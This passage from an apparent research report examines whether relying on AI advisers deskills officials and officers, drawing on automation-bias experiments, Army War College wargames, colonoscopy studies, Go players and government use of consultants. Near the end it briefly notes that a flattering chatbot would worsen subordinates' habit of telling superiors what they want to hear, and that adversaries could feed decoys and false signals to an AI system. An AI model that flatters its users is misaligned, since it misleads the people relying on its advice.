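| Switched to a wrong AI answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. By either measure, the cadets made this mistake less than half as often as the public.

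Kahn and colleagues also conclude that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, the reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it is right. Their figures don't support this well. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44% of all rounds, or about 519. The percentages are based on 516, so the researchers seem to have left out almost none of these rounds. The 44.4% would then include cadets who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already correct. This was probably true of most of them, since the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

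Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the case of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this result. A government that trained its staff only to doubt the AI adviser could make this kind of error more likely.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the young public did. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, but almost as often for an AI as for a human. Judging an unfamiliar adviser by how well it has been tested is sensible, though in this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right.

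Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' better results. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and the cadets were much less inclined than the public to think AI more accurate than people. But the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove this, and there are several other possible explanations. The public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious. The cadets were also much better at the task, although the difference in results remained after adjusting for practice scores.

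Knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain the cadets' results either, since neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice in the adjusted comparison. Something about the cadets mattered, perhaps their selection, their discipline or how seriously they took a test set by their own academy.

The result is still encouraging, because a group of future officers resisted most wrong advice when they had the means to check it. The experiment does not show how they would behave after years with an AI adviser. It also could not test whether they would notice something the adviser had left out, because participants always received a recommendation before they could revise an answer.

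### Whether officials defer to algorithms more than to people

Civil servants often have to judge people, which leaves more room for disagreement than judging a wing tip. In a study published in 2022, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

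In the first two experiments, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. A further experiment, with civil servants, found the same. The second experiment did find a different bias, in which participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person.

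Deference may therefore depend partly on whether the advice fits what the reader already believes. An analyst who regards a neighbouring government as aggressive might check an AI adviser's reassuring paper line by line, then accept an alarming one after a glance. Her average rate of deference would not show this difference.

Equal deference to algorithms and experts is also less reassuring about officials' skills than about fairness. An official might consult a human expert a few times a month but could consult an AI adviser on every paper. Even if she followed their advice at the same rate, she would lose far more practice at making her own judgments by using the AI adviser.

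### Two games at the US Army War College

The Army War College games come closer to the daily work of a strategic staff because the players had to produce plans and policies. Wilcox and Metcalf describe two games from July 2025 in which players used Donovan, a Scale AI system. In at least the first game described below, Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model on a classified network.

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a wargame about the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using AI at the start because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan, an AI tool, for a solution. The players built on the plan it produced, which looked sound but ignored limits on resources. When they realised about thirty minutes into the game that the plan would not work, one player still defended it, saying, "The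 machine said it was okay."

Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because its attachment to the plan delayed the necessary changes. This is anchoring, in which a first suggestion shapes later thinking even after people find reasons to doubt it. The player's remark also clearly shows automation bias, since the team already had the contrary evidence. It doesn't show deskilling, because the players found the flaw themselves.

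The account includes no comparison with a team that planned without AI. Planners also become attached to plans that a colleague or a general suggests, so a flawed plan from a person might have caused at least as long a delay. The AI did change the team's starting point. Although the officers had some time to think before they could use it, they asked it for a plan at the first opportunity and then had to correct that plan instead of developing their own.

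In the other game, on 1 July, Army strategists on their basic course had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they did not simply defer to it. But they never mentioned Taiwan, which was also missing from the model's output. The lead facilitator pointed this out and said student proposals had been leaving out Taiwan and regional interests ever since Taiwan stopped being a popular topic in the news.

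Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI cannot reason abductively, which they define as drawing inferences about a situation without precedent. One exercise is too little evidence for that conclusion. People have written about Taiwan and conflict with China for decades, so the model probably did not lack relevant material. The scenario and the students' papers didn't mention Taiwan, and the model may have kept to those texts. A different prompt might have been enough to make it consider Taiwan. The facilitator's remark suggests that students tended to overlook Taiwan even before this exercise.

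The authors call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential". GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its failures are weak evidence of the limits of systems available in late 2026. A newer model might have checked the Pacific plan against the available resources or raised Taiwan unprompted. The two games' findings about people will stay relevant longer. If a staff gives its AI adviser the same incomplete account of a crisis that the staff is using, the adviser's agreement is not an independent check. The facilitator noticed the gap because of experience with many earlier classes.

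### An AI adviser in the National Security Council

Senior experts were more sceptical in a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe the workshop in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*. They discussed an invented Chinese blockade of Taiwan with specialists in technology and the region, and offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military action and explain the likely consequences.

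The experts immediately asked how the system worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the human experts in the room. The AI gave them one more source of advice to assess before they could trust it, and Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that it could slow decisions down, although AI is usually promised to speed them up.

The workshop also raised the opposite possibility, that people might be reluctant to contradict an AI. One participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, at the table. An intelligence analyst might hesitate to contradict an adviser with that reputation, especially when time was short, and even experienced people with original ideas might keep quiet. But a system that questioned the group's preferred plan could make disagreement easier.

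Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agencies with the most money would probably build the most capable systems, which could give the Defense Department more influence in a crisis. A diplomat would then have to argue against advice from another department's AI system, perhaps without being able to examine how the system produced it.

The Carnegie experts may have differed from the War College team partly because they were more senior and had long careers in which to form their own views. Chivvis and Kavanagh think that prior experience with AI and training in its capabilities could be decisive. The experts were also discussing an adviser that did not exist, and it is easier to question an imaginary plan in a seminar than to discard a finished one when the game has started and the team has nothing else. The workshop shows what questions experienced people think they should ask, but not whether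 they would still ask them of a system that had been right for two years.

### How deference could become deskilling

Suppose an officer receives an AI adviser's recommendation with every file. In the first months, she works out her own view and compares the two. The recommendations are usually good, so after a year she reads them first and looks for objections. By the third year, she objects only when something looks odd. She no longer practises deciding what matters and what to propose, and she is less likely to notice when something is odd.

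Several findings together suggest a loop in which deferring to AI weakens people's skill, and weaker skill leads them to defer more. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Horowitz and Kahn found that people who did worse at a task deferred to AI more. Horowitz and Kahn also cite Chong and colleagues (2022), who found that people often blame themselves for errors and keep relying on an AI that performs badly. But these findings come from different people doing different tasks, and none shows that deference caused anyone to lose a skill.

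The order of work may matter more than how often someone defers. In the aircraft experiments, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, so even those who then switched had practised making the judgement. The War College team asked for a plan first. An officer who always starts from the machine's draft might reject a third of its recommendations and appear independent, yet get very little practice in framing a problem. A low rate of deference would therefore not rule out deskilling.

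A high rate of deference is not always harmful. Junior officials have always deferred to experienced colleagues, and many have learned from them by trying to understand their reasons. The programmers who asked their AI assistant for explanations seem to have learned in a similar way.

### A repeated game with the AI removed midway

A series of wargames could test the whole sequence if the same officers played in them over a year or more. Half the teams, chosen at random, would have an AI adviser. The adviser would stop working without warning midway through a later game, and those teams would have to finish without it. Each game would include a draft plan with hidden flaws, such as too few ships or a failure to consider an ally's interests. Judges who did not know which teams had used AI would score the results.

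A poor performance after the AI stopped could have several causes, so the organisers would need measurements at different points:

| Point in the series | What to measure | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| First game, no team has AI | Quality of decisions and share of flaws found | Starting skill |
| Later games, half the teams have AI | How often they follow flawed advice, and whether they form a view first | Deference |
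| The moment the AI stops | What players know about the situation without notes | Current picture |
| The rest of that game | Speed and quality of decisions | Ability to take over |
| A new game weeks later, no team has AI | The same as in the first game | Remaining skill |

The last game is the most useful for detecting deskilling. A team that loses its AI adviser in mid-crisis may do badly only because it doesn't know the current situation. In a new game, everyone starts with the same briefing and has time to read it. If the former AI users still do worse than expected from their first game, they are more likely to have lost skill.

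The teams without AI are just as important, because playing wargames is itself practice. In Fan's notation, the effect of AI on skill would be:

Effect = (*K*₁ − *K*₀) for teams with AI − (*K*₁ − *K*₀) for teams without AI

Suppose both groups find 60% of the flaws in the first game. In the last game, the teams without AI find 66% because they have learned from playing, while the former AI users find 50%. The effect is −10 − 6 = −16 percentage points. If the former AI users had instead found 62%, the effect would be −4 points, but they would have gained less skill than the other teams rather than lost any. The organisers should therefore analyse veterans and newcomers separately.

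Such a study would have to be much larger than a War College course. If each scored game contained ten flaws, chance alone would make a team's result vary by about 15 percentage points from game to game. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 16 points, the organisers would need about 30 teams in each group. With five officers to a team, they would need 300 officers, all available again a year later. Differences between scenarios would raise that number, although the organisers could limit the increase by randomising the order in which teams play the scenarios.

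Researchers would also have to know what the officers did between games. A planner who played four games a year without AI but used an AI adviser at her desk every day would not be a valid member of the comparison group.

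## Field studies of professions that handed work to machines or contractors

Nobody has run such a series of games. The closest equivalent comes from hospitals, where doctors have alternated between working with and without AI while researchers counted what the doctors found. Go and chess players have trained for years with programs stronger than themselves, and governments have long paid management consultants for work that officials might have done.

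### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor draws a camera back through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that used it on randomly chosen days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after AI arrived to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

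The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In Fan's notation, the study has both *K*₀ and *K*₁ for experts at work, which none of the randomised trials of AI assistance had. It has no comparison group of doctors at clinics that never got the AI.

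Without that group, anything else that changed that winter could be the cause. The patients changed a little. More of them were men, in whom doctors find more adenomas, but they were also slightly younger, and doctors find fewer adenomas in younger patients. Adjusting for age, sex and symptoms barely changed the estimate. Other differences are harder to rule out. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients, and on 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its screening programme for bowel cancer, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists.

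The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time. But the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and the clinics had room for more of these because screening had stopped. The doctors' total workload may therefore have risen much less than the number of examinations in the study.

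The results on days with AI are also puzzling. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is better than the 22.4% on days without it but no better than the 28.4% before the clinics had AI. A change in patients or schedules would produce this pattern, because it would lower the rate on both kinds of day and the AI would make up part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that if using AI weakens doctors on the days without it, earlier trials compared AI with doctors who were already below their best, and so exaggerated its benefit.

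The fall was also very uneven. The rates after AI's arrival in this table follow from the study's published counts:

| Clinic | Without AI, before its arrival | Without AI, after its arrival | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −1 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −4 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls at the two best clinics could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This is a less convincing explanation for the overall fall, since clinics that started with unusually low results should then have improved, and none did. The five women doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's change could be due to chance. Perhaps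 the most skilled doctors lost the most because they had more skill to lose, but with so few doctors, the difference could also be due to which patients each doctor happened to examine.

### Lost skill or lost attention

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Osmani pointed out that three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. After the change, the doctors also still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, whereas Bainbridge's argument is about people who no longer do the task.

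A change in attention fits these facts better. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that people who rely on such a system become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the image when AI was on. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) points out that the Budzyń study did not record how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera. If they looked more quickly, they would have found fewer adenomas even without losing any skill.

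van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor whom AI alerts to polyps may spend less effort on spotting them and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They consider this harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish figures offer them limited support. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), so the loss seems to have been among less dangerous growths, though these numbers are small. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the study's researchers said they had designed it to generate hypotheses rather than provide definitive conclusions.

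The distinction matters to a ministry because the two problems need different responses. If an officer reads cables less carefully on a day when the AI adviser isn't there to flag the important ones, a warning or a week of working alone might restore the habit. Neither would fix the problem if she can no longer tell which cables matter.

### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial did not find the effect reported in the Polish study. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

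| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI's removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the removal differed significantly from its rate before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because the three of them who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few examinations in the last phase. Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better, as would be expected by chance.

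The trial does not fully refute the Polish study. Its margin of error still includes a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%. Those doctors also did not measurably benefit from the AI while they had it, so they may have relied on it too little to be harmed by losing it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning throughout the trial, and their normal progress could have hidden some harm. The two studies also used different measures, so a drop in detection confined to small adenomas would show up in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

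Pedersen and colleagues reconcile the findings differently, suggesting that the harm may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less likely. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Much like the Polish doctors, its doctors continued to perform examinations both with and without AI, yet their detection rate without AI did not decline. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), the analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies. The doctors who had found the most adenomas before AI was installed kept improving without it, while those who had found fewer showed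 no significant change.

Doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, so this study could also have missed a small loss. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers suggest that some skill may have carried over from the examinations with AI, but they accept that studies of deskilling differ too much in method for definitive conclusions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

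In contrast, one study found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better unaided than doctors who had trained without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three Polish doctors from each group over their first 1,000 unaided examinations each. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of examinations and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, and the researchers think that frequent alerts during training had taught them to look more carefully. With only three doctors in each group, however, one unusually careful doctor could account for much of the gap, even with 1,000 examinations each.

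These studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a large and lasting loss of skill after using AI for only some examinations over a few months or years. They provide little evidence about doctors who use AI for every examination, which is closer to how an office would use an AI adviser.

### Go and chess players

Professional players of Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory, improved after machines overtook them. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Shin and colleagues' *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) analyses more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, the researchers used a program stronger than any human to compare the chance of winning after the player's choice with the chance after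 the program's choice.

Players made significantly better decisions once such programs existed. They also played more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Some of this improvement could be copying, since a move that is new in human play may be one the player saw a program make. The measure would count a copied move as an improvement too, because it scores moves by the program's evaluation. That is reasonable in Go, where programs beat human players. The study also has no control group of professionals without access to the programs, so it can't rule out other causes of the improvement.

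How players used the programs seems to have mattered. An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that observing an AI's reasoning seemed to improve human decisions. For a Go player, that means seeing which alternatives the program considered and how it rated each one, not just the move it recommended.

Chess players had training programs much earlier, when the machines were still weak. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied the spread of chess computers and found that players improved by using them in place of human partners, who were scarce in many places. But the computers did not make human mistakes, so players who trained with them did not learn to exploit those mistakes. A diplomat who rehearsed a negotiation only against an AI might likewise be unprepared for a real counterpart who is vain, badly briefed or afraid of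 his own minister.

Several features of these games made learning possible. Every game has an undisputed result, and a player can use the program afterwards to find the losing move. Professionals also play enough games to try an idea, see it fail and try again. For a staff, the most important feature may be that the rules ban machines during the contest. If a player had let the program do the thinking at home, the weakness would show in their play at the next tournament and in their ranking.

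A ministry could copy some of this by having its officers study old cases with AI and then write the next brief alone. But diplomacy lacks Go's undisputed results, so the Go study is weak evidence that diplomats would improve too. The study does show that people at the top of a difficult profession can learn from a machine that is better than they are, which we would not expect from Bainbridge's argument.

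### Consultants who did the staff work

Governments have already handed staff work to management consultants, who analyse a problem, set out options and write the paper that officials use to advise the minister. Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington (2023) argue in *The Big Con* that this has weakened the governments that depend on it. They say an organisation learns by doing, so a government that stops doing the work forgets how, and eventually knows too little to judge what its contractors deliver. Bainbridge makes a similar argument about automation.

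Theodore Agnew, then a minister in the British Cabinet Office, made the same complaint in a 2020 letter to senior officials. He wrote that reliance on consultants "infantilises the civil service" by depriving its brightest people of the most challenging work. In 2021 the government set up an in-house consultancy to do more of this work itself, but closed it less than two years later.

Agnew's complaint differs from Bainbridge's in which work people lose. Departments tend to hire consultants for large or unusual problems, so officials keep the routine work and lose the hard cases, whereas operators in Bainbridge's control room lose the routine work and keep the hard cases. The consultants' example therefore shows at most what happens when people lose practice at difficult analysis. An AI adviser that summarised cables and drafted routine briefs would instead take away practice at routine work,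 and one that also drafted the options papers would take away both kinds.

The available data measure spending and efficiency much better than skill. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported in *Use of consultants and temporary staff* (2016) that government departments had cut spending on both by about £1.5 billion since 2009–10, but that it had begun to rise again. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019) studied about 120 English hospital trusts over four years and found that those spending more on consultants tended to become slightly less efficient. This counts against the consultants' usefulness, but a hospital can become less efficient without its managers losing any skill, for instance by paying for a reorganisation that doesn't work.

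The main reply to Mazzucato and Collington is that consultants fill gaps that already exist. The British civil service shrank by about a fifth between 2010 and 2016, and then had to prepare for leaving the European Union. A department that had lost its analysts to budget cuts would hire consultants to supply the missing skill, and a later observer might conclude that the consultants had caused the gap. Spending figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. That would require a record of what a department's own staff could do before the consultants came, and no department seems to have kept one.

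Both accounts can be true, one after the other. A department hires consultants to fill a real gap, its junior officials then never get the work they would have learned from, and the gap is still there when the next problem arises.

Britain's trade negotiators are a clearer example of the second step. The European Commission negotiated trade agreements on Britain's behalf for more than four decades, while Britain belonged to the European Union and its predecessors. After the 2016 referendum, the government had to build a negotiating staff with few people who had ever done the job, and it recruited its chief negotiator from New Zealand. The cause is unusually clear because nearly all the work had moved to the Commission. Most of the officials who had negotiated before 1973 had long since retired, and their successors had never learned how, so hardly anyone in London had lost a skill they once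 had.

### What 319 knowledge workers reported

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) examines how office workers use AI, which none of the cases above does. It surveyed 319 people who used generative AI for their work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had done with it. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically, how much effort it had taken and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves.

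People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in their own ability reported more. Participants also said they spent less effort on gathering information and writing, and more on checking the AI's answers and fitting them to the task. An officer who edits an AI adviser's drafts would probably notice the same shift in their own work.

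The result is consistent with the loop in which weaker skill leads to more deference, but it can't establish that the loop exists, because the researchers asked each person only once and did not see anyone's thinking change. A person may also trust AI and think little because the task is easy, as when an official asks for an alphabetical list of participants. Thinking less about such a task is sensible and leaves more time for harder ones.

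People's ratings of their own critical thinking may also be unreliable, as Endsley found their ratings of their own understanding to be. People who find a task effortless may conclude that they did not think critically, even if they noticed an error at once because they knew the subject well. Others may have accepted a wrong answer after what felt like careful thought. Self-confidence is also a poor measure of skill. An officer who had lost the ability to weigh conflicting reports but still believed she had it would appear in such a survey among the people who think most critically.

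### The closest case to a strategic staff

The government that relies on consultants is the case most like a strategic staff with an AI adviser. Both produce papers that set out a problem and the options. In both, the official remains formally responsible while consultants or an AI do much of the thinking, and the official may wait years to learn whether the advice was good. The consultant case is also the only one of these in which the organisation decides, through its budget and assignments, which work its junior people get to practise.

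AI advisers resemble consultants only in part. Consultants are expensive, so a department has to decide each time whether it needs them. An AI adviser costs almost nothing per paper and can take over small tasks that nobody would have paid a firm to do. Consultants also leave when the contract ends, and often take much of what they learned with them. An AI adviser could keep its files in the department and explain old decisions to anyone who asked, so staff who used it to learn might end up knowing more than staff who depended on consultants.

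The closest case has the weakest evidence. The colonoscopy studies have before-and-after measurements of the same doctors, but they measure how often a doctor spots something on a screen, a task repeated many times. They do resemble staff work in that a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually never finds out, so a loss of skill becomes visible only when someone adds up the results of hundreds of examinations. A foreign ministry handles too few crises to detect a loss that way.

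What evidence there is from government itself, chiefly the case of the trade negotiators, suggests that the larger danger is to newcomers.

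## Reports from governments that use AI in staff work

Britain ran short of trade negotiators over four decades, but AI has spread through American staff offices much faster. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general-purpose chatbots, attracted more than 1.7 million users in its first nine months, out of just over three million military and civilian personnel, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. About three weeks later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure for a single week in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. ChatGPT's arrival on the platform at the end of August may explain the jump, or officials may have counted differently. If the weekly figure counts each person once, about two-thirds of the department used the platform that week, so there may be few staffs left that work without AI and could be used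 for comparison.

### What Maven and the chatbots do

The department intends ChatGPT Mil, its version of OpenAI's chatbot, for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can give it sensitive but unclassified material. ExecutiveGov's examples of possible uses include drafting transport requests and reconciling supply updates. The department is also testing AI on routine contract language, according to *Cameron Stanley*, ExecutiveGov's report on remarks by the department's chief AI officer. Officials have used GenAI.mil to produce reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

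Canter sees little downside in letting software start predictable tasks like these. Letting it write the report has a bigger downside, because an officer who compiles one learns what her office achieved that year and which of its figures don't add up.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the government, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, the Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 5,500 Marines used it in the month before a training summit in August, and that the Marine Corps opened it to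 all its commands in October. The Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application. A lieutenant still has to find out what each unit is doing unless the application fills in the answers from data feeds.

Officials told Terrill's outlet that Maven helps process about six million pages of text a day. A person who reads a page every two minutes finishes 240 in an eight-hour day, so reading six million a day would take 25,000 people. Few if any staffs ever read that much, so most of this processing probably doesn't deprive anyone of practice.

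At US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, AI now does some work that people used to do. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports an interview with the command's chief data and AI officer. The officer said specialists on the operations floor built about 33 tools in the first two weeks of the war with Iran. One summarised State Department cables that might affect the command, such as news about bases and overflight rights. Another gave the commander a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. The officer said this used to take "four to five people hours", which could mean half a day's work for one person or hours of work for several people. The Vanguard USA found no independent confirmation of the number of tools.

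Whoever compiled that summary every day would have known the state of the operation without looking it up. This knowledge is what Bainbridge means by the current picture. If the tool fails in the sixth week of a war, the command may have nobody who knows the operation in the same detail.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, does more than collate reports. According to *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), it continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but leaves the selection of targets to people. It stops short of selecting the action, the point at which harm after a failure became most likely in Onnasch and colleagues' analysis.

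### Diplomats, civil servants and a prime minister

The US State Department has its own chatbot, StateChat, which helps staff draft, translate and summarise documents. In January 2025 the British government announced a set of tools for civil servants called Humphrey. These included Redbox, which summarised papers and helped prepare briefings, and Parlex, which searched decades of parliamentary debates to show officials how members had responded to similar proposals. Officials used to learn some of this over years of working with ministers. A newcomer might learn it sooner by studying the debates Parlex found, but might not learn it at all if they only pasted the results into a brief.

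Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. His office said he did not give them sensitive information. A leader who tests an idea this way may ask staff better questions afterwards. But if the chatbot's answer is enough, no desk officer writes a brief or learns what the leader wanted to know.

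fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, a sceptical essay on American diplomacy, points to a problem with relying on officials to catch AI's mistakes. The people best able to check its answers are career officials with long knowledge of a country. Managers looking for savings may consider exactly that knowledge the easiest to replace. The essay claims that this is already happening, but it gives no case or number.

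### Whether governments have cut posts

No announced cut in Pentagon staff posts is known to be based on savings from Maven or GenAI.mil. The State Department dismissed more than 1,300 people in July 2025, but it said the reason was a reorganisation.

In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, the British chancellor, said that the civil service could lose about 10,000 jobs as departments cut their administrative costs by 15% by the end of the decade. She expected technology, including AI, to do some of the work. Administrative budgets pay for policy advice as well as personnel and communications offices. Civil servants in the British trial saved 26 minutes a day, about 6% of a working day, so AI would have to save much more time to cover the whole cut. This was a plan, and a fall in headcount would not by itself show which posts AI had replaced.

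In 2024, Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reported that a cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, could match the targeting work of some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. A finance ministry would see possible savings in that ratio, though it doesn't mean that the Army cut 1,980 posts.

Richards and Arrington want smaller headquarters. A small staff can more easily move and hide from drones and long-range fires, and the war in Ukraine has shown why that matters. They would cut most among the people who produce information and least among those with the expertise to challenge it. They also warn against cutting a post for every task that AI can do, because a staff without spare people may not survive losing a section chief during a crisis.

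Their proposal makes sense for the officers a headquarters has today but is riskier for those it will need in fifteen years, because many of the people who now produce information are probably junior, and the experts once did that work. Suppose a headquarters has 40 junior planners and 10 senior ones, and each stays for three years. About 13 juniors finish each year and compete for about three senior vacancies, so the headquarters can promote the best quarter. If it cut the junior posts to 10, it would have to promote everyone or recruit from other headquarters, which might have made the same cut.

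One prediction goes much further than any announced plan. fp21 quotes a report from Harvard's Belfer Center that forecasts AI could reduce foreign ministries' workforce to "a bare minimum" within fifteen to twenty years.

### Warnings about judgement

In Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a former US Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense recalls days with as many as thirteen meetings, when the only time to read the papers was often on the way there. The job depended on quickly applying knowledge of the office's priorities to far too much information. The former official fears that regular use of generative AI will erode the critical thinking the job required.

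The recollection is a first-hand account of the author's work from 2021 to 2024, but it describes no officials who lost a skill. The author's evidence that skills erode comes from research on other people, including the survey of knowledge workers, a study of brain activity during writing and the disputed colonoscopy study. One argument by the survey's researchers does apply well to staff work. They argue that people who hand over their thinking whenever little is at stake can practise only on serious cases.

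The author also predicts that agencies will soon hire people who have used AI at every stage of their schooling, because pupils who started their last year of high school in 2025 were the last to remember education before ChatGPT. If the author is right about the effect, junior staff could lack the skill even at an agency that kept AI away from them. The author accepts that people can safely give up some skills and wants the government to work out which ones.

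Canter's warning that too much automation will "atrophy" critical thinking is, unlike his account of the failed task, an inference from research on AI users elsewhere. He wants officers to work out who, what, when, where and why for themselves before opening an AI tool to break the problem into parts. He also sees a use for AI as a devil's advocate, since subordinates often tell their superiors what they want to hear, and a flattering chatbot would make this worse.

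Probasco, who had measured Maven's efficiency, has since written about its possible harms. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026), a notice of her August essay in Foreign Affairs, says the essay is about how growing use of AI could affect military decision-making and human judgement. The title's claim is a prediction, supported in part by her earlier research with Lauren Kahn and Ronnie Kinoshita, which Richards and Arrington cite. The three researchers drew on car and aircraft automation and on air-defence systems, including Patriot, and found that a "human in the loop" offers little protection when a system's design encourages its users to defer. Their research is better evidence that officers may fail to use their judgement than that they will lose it.

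Richards and Arrington come closest to Bainbridge's argument. They predict that officers who are out of practice at planning by hand may be unable to do it when a network goes down or the data becomes unreliable. An adversary could also feed the system decoys and false signals, which a staff with too few analysts would process quickly without recognizing them as false. Richards and Arrington describe no headquarters where this has happened.

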